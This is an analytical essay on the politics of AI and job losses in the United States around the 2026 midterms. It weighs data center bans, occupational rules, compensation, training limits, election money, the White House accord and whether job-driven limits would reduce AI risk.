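| Rules on AI in particular occupations | State legislatures, or unions and employers | The longshoremen's work rules | Deployment |
| Taxes and compensation | Congress and the president for anything large | The American response to automation in the 1960s | Neither, unless the tax is on computing power |
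| Limits on training more capable systems | Congress and the president, and eventually other countries | None in the three episodes | Development |

Of these limits, local data center bans are the easiest to pass and to get around. The technology journalist Casey Newton points out that AI companies can move to other states, to other countries "or even into space", according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). James Hargreaves made a similar move on a smaller scale when he took his spinning jennies to Nottinghamshire.

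Data center bans slow the whole industry only when there are few good places left to build. Hashim (2026) reports in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that, on the morning after the November 2026 elections, Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data center capacity. Affected projects may only be delayed, for example by a six-month pause. Analysts still expected heavy spending on AI in 2027, according to *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026).

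Even a real shortage of computing power might not slow development first. A company that ran short could serve fewer customers and keep training.

Occupational rules apply only to the deployment of AI. They work best for jobs that someone has to do in a particular place, such as unloading a ship in New Jersey. Copywriters are harder to protect because clients can buy text from anywhere. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects companies to find workarounds and heavily restricted economies to fall behind (Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*).

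Enough of these rules could slow development by reducing what AI companies expect to earn. Anthropic recorded revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A company losing that much needs investors who expect much larger sales later. A few state laws would not worry those investors much, but national rules keeping AI out of law, medicine and accounting probably would.

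Compensation is the easiest option for AI companies to accept, and some have proposed it themselves. According to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, OpenAI has suggested a 32-hour work week with no loss of pay, a public wealth fund and a robot tax. Anthropic has suggested taxes on computing power and an assistance program for displaced workers. Of these, only a tax on computing power would make training more expensive, and a high enough tax would limit AI development.

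Many workers seem to want help of this kind. *Milken-Harris Poll* (Kornbluh and Rodney, 2026) reports that 80% of Americans wanted the government to start preparing programs for workers now. Workers supported wage insurance, free training at community colleges and advance notice of layoffs. Kornbluh and Rodney conclude that these workers do not want to stop the technology, since 69% believe AI "can create more opportunity than it eliminates". But some of that 69% may still doubt that it will.

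Direct limits on training have the least to do with jobs. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed the FRONTIER Act, which covers the most capable AI models. Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger bill in early 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. These are safety measures, and they might not limit training much. If companies need approval only before release, they could still train a more capable model and use it internally.

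### What the midterms showed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026. They flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). The next day, Hashim thought they might end up with 56 of 100 senators and as many as 261 of 435 representatives.

Some Democrats and journalists saw the 2026 midterms as a vote against unregulated AI. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that voters backed AI guardrails, though she has a reason to think so as a sponsor of an AI bill. Chow (2026), in *TIME*'s *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that anger over data centers helped shape key races. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised an immediate moratorium on new data centers and unseated Governor Greg Abbott.

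But Democrats also won in places where data centers were not the main issue, and Abbott had already paused grid connections. In a *New York Times*/Siena poll where voters could name any issue as the most important to their vote, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers, while 22% named the economy. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 3% considered AI the country's most important problem.

Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements attacking technology companies or data centers, according to an analysis cited in *A generative election* (Merchant 2026). Technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics of Democratic ad spending, ahead of crime. The campaigns evidently thought the topic would help them, though they may have misjudged voters. Hashim and colleagues conclude that AI mattered mostly by adding to worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills. That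 seems about right, although no poll shows how many votes came from fear of losing work to AI.

With 56 senators, the new Democratic majority would still need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require in the Senate. If President Trump vetoed a bill, Democrats would need two-thirds of both houses to override him, which means 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives even on Hashim's highest estimate. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a safety bill after such a bad defeat, but Trump is hard to predict.

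Democrats also disagree about what to pass. Progressives favor moratoria and taxes to protect workers, such as a plan that Representatives Greg Casar and Sara Jacobs proposed in August. More business-friendly members prefer agreements that make data centers benefit their neighbors. Others want to start with disclosure rules, or to concentrate on outside audits of the most capable models. "There is no plan," one party insider told Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*

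### Election money

Some of the industry's biggest investors had spent heavily through super PACs to prevent strict regulation. Super PACs are groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The biggest network, Leading the Future, started with around $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another major donor.

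The AI company Anthropic has also given significant backing to Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards. In a June primary in New York, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had helped write a state AI safety law, while Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future did badly in November. Its affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, the only competitive general election contest the group entered, according to Hashim. Annie Andrews, who had called Graham "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

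Other totals combine AI with the cryptocurrency industry. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by the two industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. But this is weak evidence about AI money, because about $170 million of the $250 million came from crypto (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Most of the Republicans whom Public First supported in close races also lost. Republicans did very badly overall that night, which explains these results better than a revolt against AI donors.

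The donors may be losing interest anyway. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter and finished the campaign with just over $20 million (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. But companies can still lobby, and politicians who watched the attacks on Bores may fear being attacked next.

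### Federal override, China and investment

Leading the Future also wants a single national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. This would matter most for occupational rules, because states have passed most of the American laws on AI at work. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The White House (2026) proposed a national policy framework, but it had not become law by July 2026. The FRONTIER Act would override some state laws, though Hashim expects the new Congress to want narrower language. Even a broad override of AI laws might not stop a county from refusing to rezone farmland for a data center.

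Rivalry with China is a much stronger argument against limiting AI development than against compensating displaced workers, because compensation does not slow development. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a matter of national security. If the United States alone stopped training more capable models, China could catch up, so supporters of a pause need either an agreement with China or a way to hold it back. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would try to hold China back by banning exports of AI hardware.

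Governments also have a financial interest in the AI boom. Irwin and colleagues report that technology stocks fell after the election because investors feared that Democrats would slow data center construction. A long slump would hurt people with retirement savings in those stocks, and a moratorium would put construction workers out of work fairly quickly. The benefits of slowing AI would be harder for voters to see.

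Kornbluh and Rodney point out that the federal government gets more of its revenue from labor than from capital. If AI eventually displaced workers and shifted income from them to the owners of AI companies, tax revenue could fall just as more people needed help. This would give governments a good reason to tax AI more heavily, though they might then want the industry to keep growing so that it could pay those taxes.

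### What the White House accord covers

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page voluntary document that Trump called "morally binding". The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

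On December 3 the White House said the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

The accord's reported terms cover how companies check their own systems. They do not include help for displaced workers, limits on data centers or slower development. The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for Congress to do more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were already "accepting responsibility" for safety.

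A separate federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, has also focused on safety. At its first meeting, in October, it commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The administration is therefore handling safety separately from jobs, and neither effort directly helps office workers who are angry about jobs.

### Do the winners outnumber the losers?

The Transformer essay on the Luddites predicts that opposition to AI will be "noisy, full of drama and ultimately fruitless". It argues that new technology usually helps far more people than it hurts. In the 1470s Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe near Venice, asked the city's ruler to act against the printing press, which threatened his monastery's income from handwritten books. The ruler ignored him, and readers got cheaper books. Similarly, AI that replaces junior lawyers could lower legal fees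 for everyone else.

This argument is persuasive for one occupation at a time, but less convincing as an explanation of why the Luddites lost. Most people in 1812 could not vote, and many waited decades for higher wages. Their satisfaction as customers therefore cannot have influenced Parliament much, and soldiers and property owners mattered more to the outcome.

AI could also affect many occupations at once. An accountant who saves $200 on a lawyer may still support limits on AI if her own job is in danger. The essay concedes two points that weaken its prediction considerably. The professionals now at risk are more numerous and more powerful than the Luddites were, and technologies that save more labor tend to meet bigger barriers.

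Its strongest historical claim is that workers have very rarely blocked a technology entirely in the long run. Supporters of limits on AI could accept that and still want a delay. A five-year delay might let a 60-year-old translator reach retirement, or give researchers more time to make powerful models safe.

### Hall's two-point threshold

Andrew Hall, a political economist who wrote *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, predicts a real populist backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people clearly blame AI. From November 2026's rate of 4.0%, that would mean at least 6.0%.

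Hall starts from estimates that each one-point rise in unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point. A two-point rise would therefore lower it by about two points, which Hall says would have made Trump lose in 2024. This fits the result, since Trump won with 49.8% of the vote to Kamala Harris's 48.3%, and losing two points would have left him with 47.8%. He led by 1.7 points in Pennsylvania, which he needed.

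But the same arithmetic doesn't justify choosing two points as the threshold, and Hall admits that the number is arbitrary. If one point of the vote had moved from Trump to Harris, the gap between them would have changed by two points, and Harris would have won both the popular vote and Pennsylvania. So a one-point rise in unemployment could be enough to change the result of a close election, but even a four-point rise might not change a landslide.

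The estimates also come mostly from ordinary recessions, when jobs and output fall together, whereas Hall describes an economy that grows while people lose work. In that economy, voters might forgive the president's party because their savings are rising, or punish it more because other people are getting rich. Hall also notes that the link between the economy and votes has weakened as American politics has become more polarized.

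A bigger problem is that a party can lose an election over jobs without the winner limiting the technology. Unemployment was rising in 1960 when Kennedy narrowly won the presidency, and the federal government responded with training and a tax cut. Hall expects stronger demands this time, including banning AI in some sectors, requiring workers' consent to automation, and raising taxes much higher. The vote-share calculation cannot show which of these would pass.

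The unemployment rate could also be a poor warning sign. Hall cites a survey in which economists expected it to reach only 6% in 2030, about two points above the current rate, even if AI advanced rapidly. They expected a bigger fall in the share of people working or looking for work. Many people could therefore give up looking for work before the official rate reached Hall's threshold.

On the other hand, a small number of layoffs could change many votes. Hall cites research by Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg that found people judge the national economy partly by what happens to others like themselves. A lawyer with a secure job may vote differently after two friends lose theirs.

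The midterms are only a partial test of the forecast about job-driven backlash, because unemployment had not risen. Voters restricted data centers anyway, so punitive local policies do not require a two-point rise in unemployment. But if opposition to data centers is mostly about nearby construction, as Hall suspected in May, the forecast is still untested.

### Strong feelings, weak policies

Leicht thinks politicians will want to act on AI and jobs before anyone has a good plan. His test for a proposal is whether a mainstream politician would be happy to introduce it as a bill tomorrow. A universal basic income fails this test because it does not replace the meaning or bargaining power people get from work, and because a majority of Americans opposed it in 2020. Giving everyone a share of computing power fails because few voters know what they would do with it.

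Leicht also doubts that governments can steer companies towards AI that assists workers instead of replacing them, since the biggest profits seem to be in systems that work independently. If politicians have no better ideas, he expects them to reuse old ones, such as tariffs, antitrust cases and bans on automation like those at ports.

Much of this has held up. Democrats won in November without an agreed plan, and the most popular ballot measures restricted data centers rather than layoffs. Leicht did, however, underestimate the appeal of restrictions. He expected Democrats to avoid them for fear of looking hostile to technology, but many campaigned against data centers.

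Whether politicians lack useful policies depends on how bad displacement gets. Wage insurance and retraining are popular, and any mainstream politician could propose them. They would help a customer service worker who can move into nursing, but would do far less if AI replaced people in many fields at once, or could do the new job before the worker had retrained. Leicht suggests combining measures, such as temporary barriers to AI and support for industries that can hire displaced workers.

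### Using unrest to ban frontier research

Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, two philosophers at the University of Oslo, think job losses could do much more. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, they want a long-lasting ban on research into the most advanced AI because they fear such AI could wipe out humanity. Other philosophers had proposed using AI accidents to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that a serious accident might never come, or might come too late.

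They propose using anger over automation instead. If AI displaced workers quickly in many countries, unions and small businesses might campaign together and force governments to agree on a ban. The plan depends on speed because if people lost their jobs gradually, some would find new ones, governments would calm others with small concessions, and many would blame themselves.

In the short run, people who want a ban might therefore have to support faster automation and oppose labor protections or a basic income, because comfortable workers may not mobilize. Sterri and Skjelbred accept this unpleasant conclusion.

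The obvious ethical objection is that the strategy lets people suffer, or makes them suffer more, for a ban that may never pass. Sterri and Skjelbred concede that it is "ethically dubious", but reply that society already allows companies to replace workers with machines, partly because automation makes almost everyone better off in the long run. But the strategy needs displaced workers to be miserable, which a company that automates usually does not, and it would withhold the help that makes automation easier to justify. It also aims to stop AI before AI could produce most of those long-run benefits.

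The plan also faces practical objections. Mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power or increase tension between countries, either of which would make a global ban harder to agree on. It could also increase the number of skilled people angry enough to use AI for an attack. And the plan needs some activists to speed up automation while others organize the people it puts out of work. Sterri and Skjelbred worry that the plan would undermine itself if the public found out about it, and it has already been published in a journal.

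A ban could also come too late, because companies can build a dangerous model before AI has displaced many workers. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that developers need to keep selling products to satisfy investors, so widespread automation should come first. But Anthropic's losses show that investors will wait a long time for profits, and a developer could use its best models mainly for its own research.

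None of the earlier movements tried to ban research internationally, so history offers little support for the proposal. The Luddites and the Swing rioters fought over the deployment of machines and did not organize across borders. American unions today cannot agree even on data centers.

### Would job-driven limits make AI safer?

Some limits could reduce catastrophic risks, such as people losing control of AI or using it to make biological weapons, even if voters supported the limits for other reasons. A national pause on data centers would probably slow the training of more capable models, whether its supporters were worried about jobs, electricity bills or human extinction. The extra time would be valuable if researchers used it to make AI safer. Concern about jobs also brings in powerful allies. Leicht notes in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* that supporters of SB 1047, a California AI safety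 bill, sought help from the actors' union.

The argument against relying on job politics to limit AI is that the most dangerous uses may not displace any workers at first. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Irwin and colleagues report that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with the company's own research. A law protecting the jobs of accountants or truck drivers would not affect that research.

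Limiting deployment but not research could make AI more dangerous. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that investors would keep funding research during a ban on deployment while they tried to get the ban lifted. If it were lifted, companies could release much more powerful systems all at once, with little experience of how those systems behaved in ordinary use. This argument is hard to reconcile with their claim that investment stops without sales. Whether investors kept funding research would depend on how long they expected the ban to last.

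Leicht worries instead that the politics of jobs could crowd out safety altogether. Voters understand unemployment more easily than a loss of control over AI, so politicians might focus on layoffs. That had not happened by December 2026, when most federal activity on AI concerned safety. But unemployment was low, so the prediction has not had a real test.

Limits on data centers or training could reduce the risk from more powerful AI models, unless companies moved somewhere with weaker oversight. Rules protecting particular occupations would probably do little to reduce it. Generous government payments to displaced workers could make a pause less likely, because they might remove the workers' main reason for supporting one while companies kept training more powerful models.
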